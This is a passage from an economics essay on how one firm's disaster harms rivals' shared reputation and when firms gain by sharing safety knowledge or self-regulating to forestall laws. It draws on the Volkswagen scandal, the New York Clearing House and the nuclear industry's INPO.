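| Effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Cars per year | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational spillover | −244,607 | −34.6% |
| Customers leaving Volkswagen | +77,342 | +11.0% |
| Changed taste for diesel | +1,300 | +0.2% |
| Net effect | −165,965 | −23.5% |

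The net loss was worth $7.7 billion. The three makes lost about three customers to the spillover for every one they gained from Volkswagen. The simulation holds car prices fixed, but Bachmann and colleagues found similar results when they let manufacturers adjust prices.

Bachmann and colleagues doubt that buyers suspected BMW and Mercedes-Benz of cheating too. The university researchers whose tests led to the discovery of Volkswagen's cheating had also tested a BMW, which passed. Google searches for Volkswagen soared, but searches for BMW and Mercedes stayed within their normal range. On Twitter, the share of posts that were positive about the other German makes fell by 3.5 percentage points, from 12.3% in August, but the share of negative posts hardly changed, whereas negative posts about Volkswagen jumped.

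This seems to be good evidence that few people thought BMW had been caught doing anything. It is weaker evidence against a vague suspicion, because a buyer who has become wary of German cars can look at a Lexus without searching for anything or posting about it. But a lost sale does the other German firms the same harm whether the buyer thought BMW had been caught or was only vaguely suspicious.

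The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimated fall in valuation is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $4,200 to a gain of about $100. Summarising the different versions of each car another way gives a larger and more precise estimate. Both estimates use only one year of data from after the scandal, and the three makes belonged to two companies, BMW and Daimler. Any other trouble those companies had in the American market in 2016 would be mistaken for spillover.

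The two methods also give different results. If the German makes had lost 23.5% of their sales while other makes' sales barely changed, the simple comparison should have shown a gap of about that size, not 9 points. The periods differ slightly, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. A 9-point gap would mean lost sales of only about 60,000 cars a year.

The estimates also changed a lot between versions. In an earlier version, also from 2019, Bachmann and colleagues put the net loss at about 105,000 cars worth $5.2 billion, but the loss they attributed to reputation, 472,084 cars, was almost twice as large as in the final version. The earlier version also found that buyers turning away from diesel added to the losses, but the final version shows almost no such effect. They kept the 34.6% figure for the spillover when the paper appeared in a journal in 2023.

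In every version, the spillover outweighed the gain in customers, but the harm was mostly confined to German companies. In the model, the scandal slightly raised sales of American, Japanese and Korean cars, so most of Volkswagen's competitors had no reputational reason to wish they had prevented it.

### Toys and milk

In 2007 companies in the United States recalled a large number of toys, most of them made in China and many because of lead paint. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found that sales of toys for infants and preschool children fell that Christmas even at manufacturers that had recalled nothing. However, a company that recalled one type of toy didn't lose an unusual amount of sales in its other types. Parents seem to have avoided the types of toy that had been recalled more than the companies that had recalled them.

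In 2008 Chinese investigators found melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted milk appear richer in protein, in the products of several dairy companies. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2021) compared these companies' exports with those of other Chinese dairy firms. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national trend for industry, and the fall at uncontaminated firms was 64% as large. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected firms. The damage was smaller in countries where people knew more about who was involved, as one would expect if it arose partly because people couldn't tell the firms apart.

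### Why airlines suffer less

Air crashes kill far more people than a typical chemical accident, but they seem to do other airlines little harm. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that a fatal crash cost the airline only about 1% of its share value, and found little sign that passengers avoided its competitors. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) found that other airlines' shares did better the more their routes overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. Airlines that flew elsewhere were also exposed to the public's fear of flying, but could not pick up the crashed airline's nervous passengers.

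This may be partly because a traveller who needs to cross a continent in a day can only choose another airline, whereas drivers who no longer wanted German cars and foreign importers of Chinese milk could buy from another country.

Familiarity may matter too. Barnett and King cite Slovic and Weber (2002), who argue that an accident in a well-understood system, such as a train crash, causes little wider alarm even if many people die, whereas a small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a nuclear waste store, can cause widespread alarm because people take it as a warning of worse to come. By the 1980s the public had decades of experience with air crashes, but Three Mile Island was the first serious accident at an American commercial reactor.

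Deliberate wrongdoing might also spread more distrust than an accident, since Volkswagen and the dairy companies had both deceived their customers. But it can't be necessary for rivals to be harmed, because Three Mile Island and most chemical accidents involved no fraud.

These cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters most. Barnett and King's study is more informative on this point because it compares similar accidents within one industry. If their estimates are right, the harm an accident did to other firms depended heavily on how alarmed people already were.

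## When does a shared reputation make sharing worth its cost?

Even a firm that would suffer badly from a rival's disaster may do better to keep its safety knowledge to itself. Sharing only makes the disaster less likely, while the firm gives up its advantage for certain. A firm gains by sharing when

Δp × (s − d) > c

Here Δp is the fall in the rival's yearly risk of disaster, s is the spillover harm the firm would suffer from that disaster, d is its customer gain, and c is the advantage it gives up each year by sharing.

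### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A firm knows a technique that would cut a rival's yearly risk of disaster from 4% to 2%. The disaster would cost the firm $3 billion in spillover harm and bring it $1 billion of business from the rival's customers, a net loss of $2 billion. Lowering the chance of that loss by 2 percentage points is worth $40 million a year on average. If keeping the technique to itself is worth $25 million a year, the firm should share it. The firm would do better not to share if the disaster would bring it enough additional business from the rival's customers.

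| Customer gain (d) | Net harm from the disaster (s − d) | Yearly gain from sharing, before cost | Best choice if sharing costs $25 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $40 million | Share |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $20 million | Keep the technique |
| $4 billion | −$1 billion | −$20 million | Keep the technique, and profit if the rival fails |

Sharing pays if the customer gain is below $1.75 billion. Above $3 billion, the firm would lose money by sharing even a technique with no commercial value.

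The measured losses suggest that the gain from sharing is often small. Event studies estimate s − d directly. Even in the years just after Bhopal, Barnett and King found that a typical chemical accident cost other firms in the industry 1.1% of their value, or $110 million for a firm worth $10 billion. Cutting a rival's yearly accident risk by 2 percentage points would then be worth $2.2 million a year to that firm. The Volkswagen scandal cost the other German makes an estimated $7.7 billion in US sales. If a tenth of that was profit, a 2-point cut in the yearly risk of such a scandal would have been worth about $15 million a year to all of them together, or more if the damage lasted. A firm is unlikely to give up much of an advantage for sums like these, so the motive is strong only when the feared disaster is much larger or when sharing the knowledge gives up almost no advantage.

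Other firms benefit from the sharing too, so each is tempted to wait for another to do it. Suppose four careful firms would each gain $40 million a year if a fifth, careless firm had the technique, but whichever of them shares it gives up $60 million. None will share alone, although together they would gain $160 million. They could split the cost and pay $15 million each. Even if sharing cost only $25 million, each would rather one of the other three did it.

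Δp is also easy to overestimate, because the rival has to act on what it learns. Etienne (2015), in *Making sense of inter-organizational ‘safe spaces’ in business regulation*, cites the view that BP could have prevented the accident at its Texas City refinery if it had spread and applied the lessons of past failures across its American refining business. A company that struggles to learn from its own plants may not learn much from a competitor's. Wood, Koutelos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, also question how effectively hazardous industries use accident information, given recent accidents in OECD countries.

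### Techniques, research and admissions of failure

A technique a firm already has is usually the easiest safety knowledge to share. The firm can't recover what it spent on development by staying quiet, so c includes only the lost advantage.

New research is harder to justify. In the example, a project costing $30 million a year would raise the total cost of sharing to $55 million, more than the $40 million gain. The firm would start the project only if the results also made its own product safer or better. Rivals that expect to get the results free have a reason to let another firm pay for them.

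Admitting a failure can bring embarrassment, lawsuits or prosecution. Etienne drew on about 60 interviews, from a 2010–2013 project, with safety managers, trade association staff and regulators in the French and British chemical and oil industries. Many said that safety engineers want to share everything with their peers, and some blamed lawyers for companies' reluctance. But the managers also worried that inspectors would act on what they heard. At some regional meetings in Britain, regulators informally agreed not to do so, but one manager remembered an inspector taking notes and talking about visiting the company concerned.

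Some trade associations have made it less damaging for firms to admit incidents by controlling who sees the details. The British oil refiners' association circulated detailed notes on incidents among its members and gave everyone else much vaguer alerts.

Etienne, however, doubts that secrecy matters as much as firms think. France's public database of industrial incidents gives locations but not company names. In Provence, inspectors pressed companies to report more, and incidents also appeared online with identifying details. The database lists 739 incidents at manufacturers there for 2002–13, compared with 418 in Nord-Pas-de-Calais, which had a similar number of highly hazardous sites but less openness. In the six years before 2002, Nord-Pas-de-Calais had the higher total. Provence may simply have had more accidents. The law also required firms to report these incidents to a regulator,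 so the figures are only indirect evidence about what firms will tell competitors.

A firm may be more willing to admit a problem than to share its solution. A safety manager at a British chemical company was willing to discuss the lessons of an incident but told Etienne, "I wouldn't share how this was resolved." The company had worked to solve a problem that its competitors might still have.

### Why help should go to the least careful firm

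When the public judges an industry by its least safe firm, careful firms can't improve the industry's reputation by becoming more careful themselves. Suppose people rate each firm's safety out of ten and give the whole industry the lowest firm's score. If four firms score 8 and one scores 3, raising a good firm to 9 doesn't change the industry's score, but raising the weak firm to 5 lifts the score all five share from 3 to 5. The weak firm is the best one to help until it reaches 8.

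The least careful firm may be the best one to help even if the public reacts less harshly than that. A technique that halves the risk of disaster lowers it by 2 percentage points at a firm with a 4% risk, but by only half a point at a firm with a 1% risk. If the careless firm is also small, its rivals could win few customers from it after an accident, though the accident could frighten the public as much as one at a larger firm.

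The firm could also sell the technique instead of giving it away. If a disaster would cost the rival $10 billion, cutting its annual risk by 2 percentage points is worth $200 million a year to it, far more than the $25 million the sharer gives up. A rival that understood its own danger should be willing to pay. Giving the technique away makes more sense when the rival underestimates its risk, as careless firms probably often do. But a firm that expects help from its rivals has less reason to spend money on safety itself.

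The European chlorine producers that worked together to restore their reputation still share a good deal of safety knowledge. Their trade association, Euro Chlor, circulates reports of incidents and near misses among its members through a quarterly newsletter and an internal website, and uses the lessons in its guidelines. Its public website lists more than 340 technical and best-practice documents, one of which describes a scheme for safety visits to customers that buy chlorine in bulk. Such visits make sense for producers worried about their collective reputation, because an accident at a customer's plant could also turn people against chlorine, and the customer is not a competitor.

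The contrast between the technical library and the members-only incident reports would make sense if failures are more awkward to share than techniques. Euro Chlor's *Incident Reporting and Experience Sharing Workshop* (2018) was similarly open only to members that produce chlorine, and 27 people from 16 companies had registered by March of that year.

Many of Etienne's interviewees in France called the chlorine producers a model and said sharing information about incidents had made their plants much safer. But a French regulator said the arrangement had worked in the 1980s and "sank" in the 1990s, when financial investors bought the companies. A safety manager blamed the industry's fragmentation for the decline. The technical work has continued, since Euro Chlor (2026) lists guides with new editions from October and November 2025. It is harder to tell whether companies are still as frank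 about their own failures. The producers also send every member the same newsletter. A special effort to help the least careful member would be stronger evidence that they share information to protect their reputation.

### Cheaper answers to the same threat

Sharing safety knowledge makes a rival's disaster less likely. A firm can instead try to limit the damage such a disaster would do to it, which may cost less.

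Firms can also protect their shared reputation through public relations. Yue and Ingram point out that a shared fishery recovers only if people fish differently, whereas an industry's reputation can improve without any change in its conduct. In the worked example, a campaign that reduced the spillover harm from $3 billion to $2 billion would save the firm $40 million a year on average, as much as sharing the technique. It would also halve the value of sharing to $20 million, less than the $25 million that sharing costs, so good publicity can remove a firm's reason to make its rivals safer.

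Staying silent takes even less effort, and Etienne cites organisation theorists who regard silence as the default response of most organisations. A firm can hide near misses this way, but it can't hide a fatal explosion, and the explosion will probably look worse if investigators find that the firm concealed earlier warnings.

A firm that sets itself apart from its industry suffers less when a rival fails and can win more of that rival's customers. It has little reason to share safety knowledge, especially since sharing would make it less distinct. However, few firms manage to set themselves apart, as Nike and Starbucks discovered.

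Certification can help where a firm's own claims don't persuade people. An independent body inspects each firm and publishes the results, so a disaster at an uncertified firm does less harm to the certified ones. But buyers may not know which programme to trust when several compete. Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, count at least seven competing certification programmes for coffee, more than 30 for forest products and more than 40 for textiles. Yue and Ingram add that poor performers gain most from a better collective reputation, so a voluntary programme that can't exclude them may attract the worst performers.

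### The New York Clearing House

New York's banks combined silence, mutual support and exclusion. Depositors in the nineteenth century couldn't easily judge whether a bank was sound, so one bank's failure could start runs on others. A sound bank might then have to sell its assets cheaply to raise cash, and fail as well.

In 1853, 52 banks founded the New York Clearing House Association to settle cheques with one another, and it soon began supporting members during panics. It tried pooling members' cash reserves, but this gave careful banks no reward for contributing and let reckless ones take more risks. The association later relied on loan certificates, which a bank short of cash could use instead of currency to settle its debts to other members. Borrowers paid the lending banks 6% to 10% interest, so careful banks earned something by helping and weak banks had a reason to borrow only when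 necessary. If a borrower failed, the members divided the loss in proportion to their capital.

Gorton and Tallman's *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (2016) describes how clearing houses also cut off information about individual banks during severe panics. Depositors could no longer identify the weakest member, but they had less need to, because all the members were jointly liable for the loan certificates. Withholding information would hardly have reassured depositors as much without that joint liability.

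In return, members had to report their condition every week and let the association inspect their books at any time. The association could also expel a bank that refused to share the burden of a crisis. Yue and Ingram report that membership reduced a bank's failure rate by 56%, after adjusting for differences between the banks that joined and those that didn't. Manhattan's commercial banks as a whole, including non-members, also failed less often after the association began to regulate the market.

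Over time the association became more exclusive. It raised its minimum capital requirement tenfold, and the share of Manhattan's banking firms that belonged fell from 90% in 1853 to less than 40% by 1907. It also kept out trust companies, which had started out managing rich people's money but had come to compete with banks for deposits. On 22 October 1907 the Knickerbocker Trust Company, the third largest in New York, asked for an emergency loan. The association refused because Knickerbocker wasn't a member, and Knickerbocker failed. Ten banks and trust companies in the New York area failed between 22 and 25 October.

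This exclusiveness hurt members too. Yue and colleagues found that when the share of banking firms outside the association rose by 14 percentage points, the odds that a member would fail were 2.5 times as high. They adjusted for the number of banks and the 1907 panic, but much else changed in New York banking over those sixty years. They argue that the leading banks misjudged how far trouble at trust companies would spread to banks. In the inequality, this means the banks underestimated s when a competitor was in trouble. The panic helped discredit private regulation, and the Federal Reserve took over the association's role in 1914.

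Exclusion works even less well for safety knowledge. The association could charge for a loan and get the money back, but a firm can't take back a technique once a rival has learned it. If firms shut a careless rival out of their safety meetings, that rival is still just as likely to have an accident. Exclusion helps the other firms only if the threat of it makes the rival more careful, or if the public stops associating the rival with them.

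### What favours sharing

Sharing is the best response when a disaster would be too large and too public for silence or advertising to contain, and when people would blame careful firms no matter how hard they tried to set themselves apart. Customers must also be more likely to give up the product than to switch suppliers, and the rival must be able and willing to use what it learns.

The firms also have to trust one another. New York's bankers had settled cheques together before they supported one another in panics. Their association had only 50 to 60 members even when it regulated the market, and all belonged to one close community. Clothing companies in California lacked that experience of working together in 1995, when a scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte damaged them all. Some proposed an alliance against sweatshops, but it never formed because their competitors suspected a ploy to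 gain an advantage.

Firms that make the same product in the same way can learn most from one another's accidents, but a meeting between such close competitors can look like a cartel. Etienne found that managers worried about this after European authorities had acted against many cartels in the chemical industry. At one regional safety meeting in Britain, the trade association began by warning everyone not to discuss prices or costs. Yue and Ingram say that antitrust law also prevents a modern industry body from disciplining its members as the New York bankers did. Firms can still share their safety knowledge with a careless rival, but they may need an outside certifier or the government to make the rival use it.

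## How can sharing safety knowledge hold off regulation?

Firms often want to avoid binding safety rules because they expect them to cost more than voluntary measures and to leave less choice about how to comply. Sharing safety knowledge can help by shrinking the industry's safety problem. Passing a law requires somebody to draft a bill, find allies for it and take time from other work, so an industry can avoid one by reducing the problem until a law no longer seems worth that effort, even if the problem isn't completely solved.

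### When is a law worth a legislator's trouble?

Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, modelled this calculation for a monopoly that charges high prices. Any legislator can propose a bill to regulate the firm, at a cost K in time and effort. One proposal is enough, and if anybody makes it, every legislator enjoys the benefit B, which is larger the more good the regulation would do. The legislators see the firm's price before they decide. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, sets out the resulting formula, in which N is the number of legislators:

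chance of regulation = 1 − (K/B)^(N/(N − 1))

With 100 legislators the exponent is almost 1, which gives the following chances.

| Benefit of a bill compared with the cost of proposing it | Chance of regulation |
|---|---|
| 4 times the cost | 75% |
| 2 times the cost | 50% |
| 1.25 times the cost | 20% |
| No more than the cost | 0% |

Legislators free-ride too. If there were only two of them, a bill worth four times the effort it takes would have a 94% chance of passing, but with 100 the chance would be lower because each would be more willing to leave the work to someone else.

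The firm responds by charging less than it would without the threat of regulation. It gives up some profit now because a lower price reduces what a law could achieve. Saglam extended the model to legislators who don't know the firm's costs. In his simulations the threatened firm still kept its price down, and a firm with very high costs sometimes charged even less than the regulator would have required.

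The same reasoning applies to a dangerous product, with risk in place of price. A monopolist has to charge less to reassure legislators, because they can look up its price. But they have no way to look up the chance of a disaster, so a firm with a dangerous product may be able to reassure them without making it any safer.

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied how a regulator negotiates with polluters when a law is possible. According to their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a regulator and a single firm can always find terms that suit both, but how much the firm cuts its pollution depends on how likely the law is. For example, if a law would cost a firm $500 million, the firm should accept voluntary measures that cost up to $200 million when the law has a 40% chance of passing, but only up to $50 million when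 the chance is 10%. If the threat is strong enough, firms can cut pollution by as much as would be best for society, though they may cut it by less.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare consumers who campaign for a law to a new competitor entering a market. Firms normally deter a competitor by making entry less profitable, but they deter a campaign by making consumers better off, since people who already have most of what they want won't pay to organise for the rest. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them $30 million. Voluntary improvements worth a little over $70 million would stop the campaign. If campaigning cost $80 million, improvements worth just over $20 million would stop it. Firms can therefore hold off a law most cheaply when the people it would protect find it hard to organise.

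Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals across US states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. States with higher membership had larger cuts in releases. This is good evidence that firms respond to environmental pressure, but weaker evidence that they were trying to prevent a law. Members of conservation groups also boycott, sue and complain to plant managers, and states with many members may enforce existing laws more strictly.

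### Why a leader needs its rivals to improve

A safety law normally covers a whole industry, so legislators have to consider how much harm it would prevent across all the firms. Suppose they will propose a bill only if it would prevent at least $60 million of harm a year. Four careful firms each cause $10 million of preventable harm a year and a fifth, careless firm causes $70 million, for a total of $110 million. Even if the four careful firms became perfectly safe, $70 million would remain and the legislators would propose the bill. If the four instead taught the fifth to be as safe as they are, the total would fall to $50 million and the legislators would not propose it. Once a careful firm has fixed its own problems, helping its rivals may be the only way left to weaken the case for a law.

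The benefits of sharing a technique can also last longer than the price restraint in Glazer and McMillan's model. A monopolist can raise its price again when legislators lose interest, but a rival that has learned a safer method will probably keep using it if it costs little to run. Sharing incident reports lacks this advantage because firms have to keep sending them and can stop when the threat of regulation fades.

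### Who pays for holding off a law?

Every firm benefits when a law fails, including firms that did nothing to stop the law. Suppose binding rules would cost each of five firms $500 million. Cooperating on safety costs a firm $60 million, and each firm that takes part lowers the chance that the rules pass by 4 percentage points. If all five take part, the chance falls by 20 points, which saves each firm an expected $100 million, or $40 million after the cost of cooperating.

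But a firm's own participation accounts for only 4 of those points, worth $20 million to it. Dropping out saves it $60 million, so it is $40 million better off staying out, whatever the others do. If every firm reasons like this, none cooperates, although all five would gain if they all did. *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements* (Carraro, Brau and Golfetto, 2001) analyses pollution agreements with a similar structure, in which the benefit grows with each firm that signs and the firms that stay out still share in it.

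A firm with enough at stake would cooperate even if its rivals did not. Cutting the chance of regulation by four percentage points is worth $60 million to a firm that the rules would cost $1.5 billion. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) likewise suggests that the firms that join voluntary programmes are those that would lose most if the programmes failed.

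Other firms may cooperate only if somebody can punish them for dropping out. Lenox gives the example of New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfish. Companies can't lawfully destroy a rival's property, and antitrust law stops them from jointly boycotting a rival. They can write penalties into a voluntary programme, but a firm can avoid those by leaving. They can't stop a firm that leaves from benefiting when regulation is held off, because no firm has to follow a law that doesn't pass. They could stop sharing safety knowledge with that firm, but if it is the careless one, its poor safety would remain the best argument for a law.

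*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows that some firms may cooperate without any punishment if the government sets a clear target. In its example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't meet that target on their own. If both firms take part, each cuts to 8 units, but if only one does, it has to cut to 6.

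| | The other firm takes part | The other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that takes part earns | $96 | $84 |
| A firm that stays out earns | $100 | $64 |

A firm does better by staying out if it expects the other firm to take part. Otherwise, it does better by meeting the whole target alone, because it earns $84 instead of the $64 left after the tax. One firm therefore does all the work while the other free-rides, but the industry still meets the target.

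With more firms, the group that takes part is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. No member leaves, because the group would then collapse and the tax would follow. Sometimes it is also a stable outcome for no firm to take part.

The five firms could cooperate for the same reason. Suppose that cooperation had no effect on legislators until four firms joined, then lowered the chance of the rules by the full 20 points. Each of the four would stay, since leaving would save it $60 million and cost it $100 million. The fifth would free-ride. But no firm would gain by joining first. Whether firms cooperate voluntarily therefore depends partly on whether legislators are reassured gradually or only once enough firms have joined.

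A single free-rider matters less for pollution than for safety. If one of two factories on a river cuts its emissions by enough to make up for the other, the river is as clean as if both had cut equally. But extra care at one firm does nothing to stop an explosion at a careless one. The regulator in Dawson and Segerson's example can ignore the free-rider, but in a hazardous industry the free-rider may be the firm that worries legislators.

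### How little will reassure people?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voluntary programmes affect the demand for laws. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials in the United States whether the government should impose strict environmental rules. They then described voluntary steps that companies might take and asked again. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, which campaigns to protect birds.

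The study's supporting information gives the questions on all six issues, from bluefin tuna to wind turbines. For cars, the strict rule would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. In the voluntary versions, either all car companies or half of them promised 50 miles per gallon (a demanding programme) or 40 (a modest one). The researchers chose 40 because it was close to what federal rules already required.

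Even modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations based on these results, in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, 16% if all joined a modest programme and 4% if all joined a demanding one. Programmes that only half the companies joined made little difference. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing", a show of environmental concern with little action behind it, "may be effective".

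If legislators respond in the same way, most of the fall in the chance of a law comes somewhere between half the firms joining and all of them joining, rather than in equal steps as in the five-firm example. The last few firms to join may therefore each make a large difference. A leader then has good reason to win over the laggards, for instance by offering them free safety knowledge. But laggards will join more readily if the programme requires little of them, so firms that care mainly about holding off a law may do best with a weak standard that everybody accepts.

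The experiments probably overstate how easily firms can do this. Respondents were told that the companies would take the voluntary steps, and no campaigner pointed out that they might not. Most of the strict rules were outright bans, so many people may have welcomed a middle course. The study also dealt with continuing environmental problems, and people may be harder to reassure just after a disaster. It covered changes in companies' conduct but not the sharing of knowledge between rivals.

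### Do firms keep such promises?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when committing to self-regulate improved compliance. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Managers who committed without being threatened may have been more conscientious from the start, which may explain part of the result.

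In the economic models, a stronger threat produces more voluntary effort. The finding about threats can be reconciled with this if threats lead firms to make promises and inspections lead them to keep those promises. A possible law for the whole industry also differs from a threat of sanctions against one site, because managers may still feel that they chose to act.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that sites that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised those sites less. Both results held only for sites with clean records. This is discouraging for a leading firm that hopes to avoid a law by sharing its methods with the industry's worst performer, because the worst performer may well join a self-policing programme and then change little.

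If firms keep their promises because they are closely inspected, a voluntary programme that leads the government to inspect them less makes its own success less likely. Activists might fill part of the gap. Short told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that they can provide "another set of eyeballs". But they can't enter a plant without permission, and they will find it much harder to check whether a firm has adopted a rival's safety method than whether smoke is coming from its chimney.

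### When sharing brings rules closer

Firms often oppose a safety rule by arguing that nobody could comply at a reasonable cost. A firm that shares a working technique undermines that argument. If the industry writes the technique up as a common standard, it also saves legislators much of the work of drafting a bill, which Glazer and McMillan call K.

If every firm has adopted the standard, B falls as well, because a law would change little. The industry is most exposed when only some firms have adopted it, because legislators then have proof that the standard works and a law would still change what the other firms do. The firms that already comply may support a law. In the five-firm example, the four firms already paying $60 million each would lose nothing from a mild rule that made the fifth do the same, and each would gain $20 million if the rule lowered the chance of harsher ones by another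 4 percentage points.

Incident reports can also strengthen the case for a law by showing legislators that a product is more dangerous than they thought. Suppose legislators believe a bill is worth twice what it would cost to propose, which gives it a 50% chance. If a series of near misses then becomes public and they double their estimate of the bill's value, its chance rises to 75%. To bring the chance back to 50%, the firms would have to halve the harm a law could prevent and persuade legislators that they had done so. Toffel and Short's sites with clean records did receive lighter scrutiny, but from officials enforcing an existing law. Legislators deciding whether to pass a new one may react differently.

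A firm may also want regulation. A leading firm can gain by supporting a standard that is cheap for it and expensive for its rivals, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Saglam summarises a model of this by Vincenzo Denicolò (2008), in which two firms compete and the regulator doesn't know what compliance would cost them. The firm with lower compliance costs does more than the law requires to show the regulator that compliance is cheap, and the regulator responds with a stricter standard. In a model by Anthony Heyes (2005), which Saglam also describes, firms with high compliance costs instead self-regulate to reveal those costs and so obtain milder rules.

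A leader that wants to raise its rivals' costs should show that its technique works but keep the method to itself. Suppose a new standard would cost the leader $20 million and its rival $120 million, and that the rival would have to raise its prices, so customers worth $50 million would switch to the leader. The leader would gain a net $30 million from the standard. If it taught its rival to comply for $20 million too, it would win none of those customers and would lose $20 million. Volvo's free seat belt patent fits this motive poorly, since a carmaker that wanted a seat belt rule to hurt its competitors would have done better to charge them for the patent.

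### When does the public gain?

The public can benefit when an industry makes voluntary improvements to avoid a law. The improvements may come sooner than a law would, and the government saves the expense of writing and enforcing rules. But self-regulation can also delay a law that is still needed. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), a theoretical study of regulators, activists and firms, finds both lower administrative costs and delay.

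Voluntary action can be wasteful even if it achieves as much as the law would. In Dawson and Segerson's example, one firm meets the target alone and gives up $16 of profit. Under the tax, two firms would have cut equally and given up $8 between them, not counting the tax itself. The industry still prefers the voluntary route because it avoids the tax.

A voluntary programme can hold off regulation only if regulation would have come without it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case the programme hasn't displaced a tax, and even a weak programme may be better than nothing. Years without a law after a voluntary programme begins are therefore poor evidence that the programme prevented one.

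Where a law was a real possibility, the result depends on how good the law would have been. Suppose the rules facing the five firms have a 50% chance of passing, which full cooperation lowers to 30%. The rules would cost the firms $2.5 billion in total, and cooperation costs them $300 million. If the rules would prevent $4 billion of harm, cooperation has to prevent about $860 million of harm by itself before society, including the firms, is better off. If the rules would prevent only $2 billion of harm, less than they cost, cooperation needs to prevent only about $290 million.

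Each firm gains $40 million in both cases as long as legislators are reassured, however much harm the firms prevent. Their interest matches the public's only if legislators can tell real improvements from apparent ones. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a government should keep inspecting an industry it allows to write its own safety rules.

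## What happened in nuclear power, chemicals, offshore oil and aviation?

The American nuclear, chemical, offshore oil and airline industries all built organisations for sharing safety knowledge, usually after a disaster. Nuclear utilities went furthest. They inspect one another's plants and help the worst performers. Chemical companies adopted a common programme that seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. Oil companies mainly shared equipment for containing a spill. Airlines pool data on near misses even though they compete for passengers.

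### Nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 resulted partly from a failure to share safety knowledge. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. Davis-Besse escaped serious damage because its reactor was running at low power. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, although the same company had built both reactors.

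The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident told the utilities to set and police their own standards, alongside strict federal ones. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO worked in 2010, when that commission was considering it as a model for oil drillers.

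INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were INPO's own inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two reviewing their findings. Because so many inspectors worked at other plants, they could take home any good methods they saw.

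INPO posted the lessons on a private website without naming the nuclear site they came from. Once a year its president met alone with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting, and some of them might then offer to lend staff to the struggling plant. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

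The utilities also had a direct financial interest in one another's safety. They insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could read INPO's grades and charged highly rated sites less. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the alternative. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more harm to the public than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million a reactor. An accident at one plant can therefore cost other owners money even if it doesn't change what the public thinks of them.

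The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backed up INPO, which told it about serious problems at particular plants. The oil spill commission describes how the two worked together at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported widespread problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled extra inspections, but the company's response didn't satisfy it. After this peer pressure had failed for more than two years, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

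The evidence for the reputation motive is stronger in nuclear power than in the other three industries. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying after Three Mile Island, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The utilities also gave the weakest plants extra help, and did so in private, as firms with that worry would be expected to. An industry that mainly wanted to impress legislators would have had more reason to publish its grades, or at least the good ones.

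The utilities held off one set of rules for a time. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue requirements for training plant staff. The NRC relied instead on INPO's accreditation of the utilities' training, until a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the law required binding rules. But the NRC still tightened many other rules after the accident.

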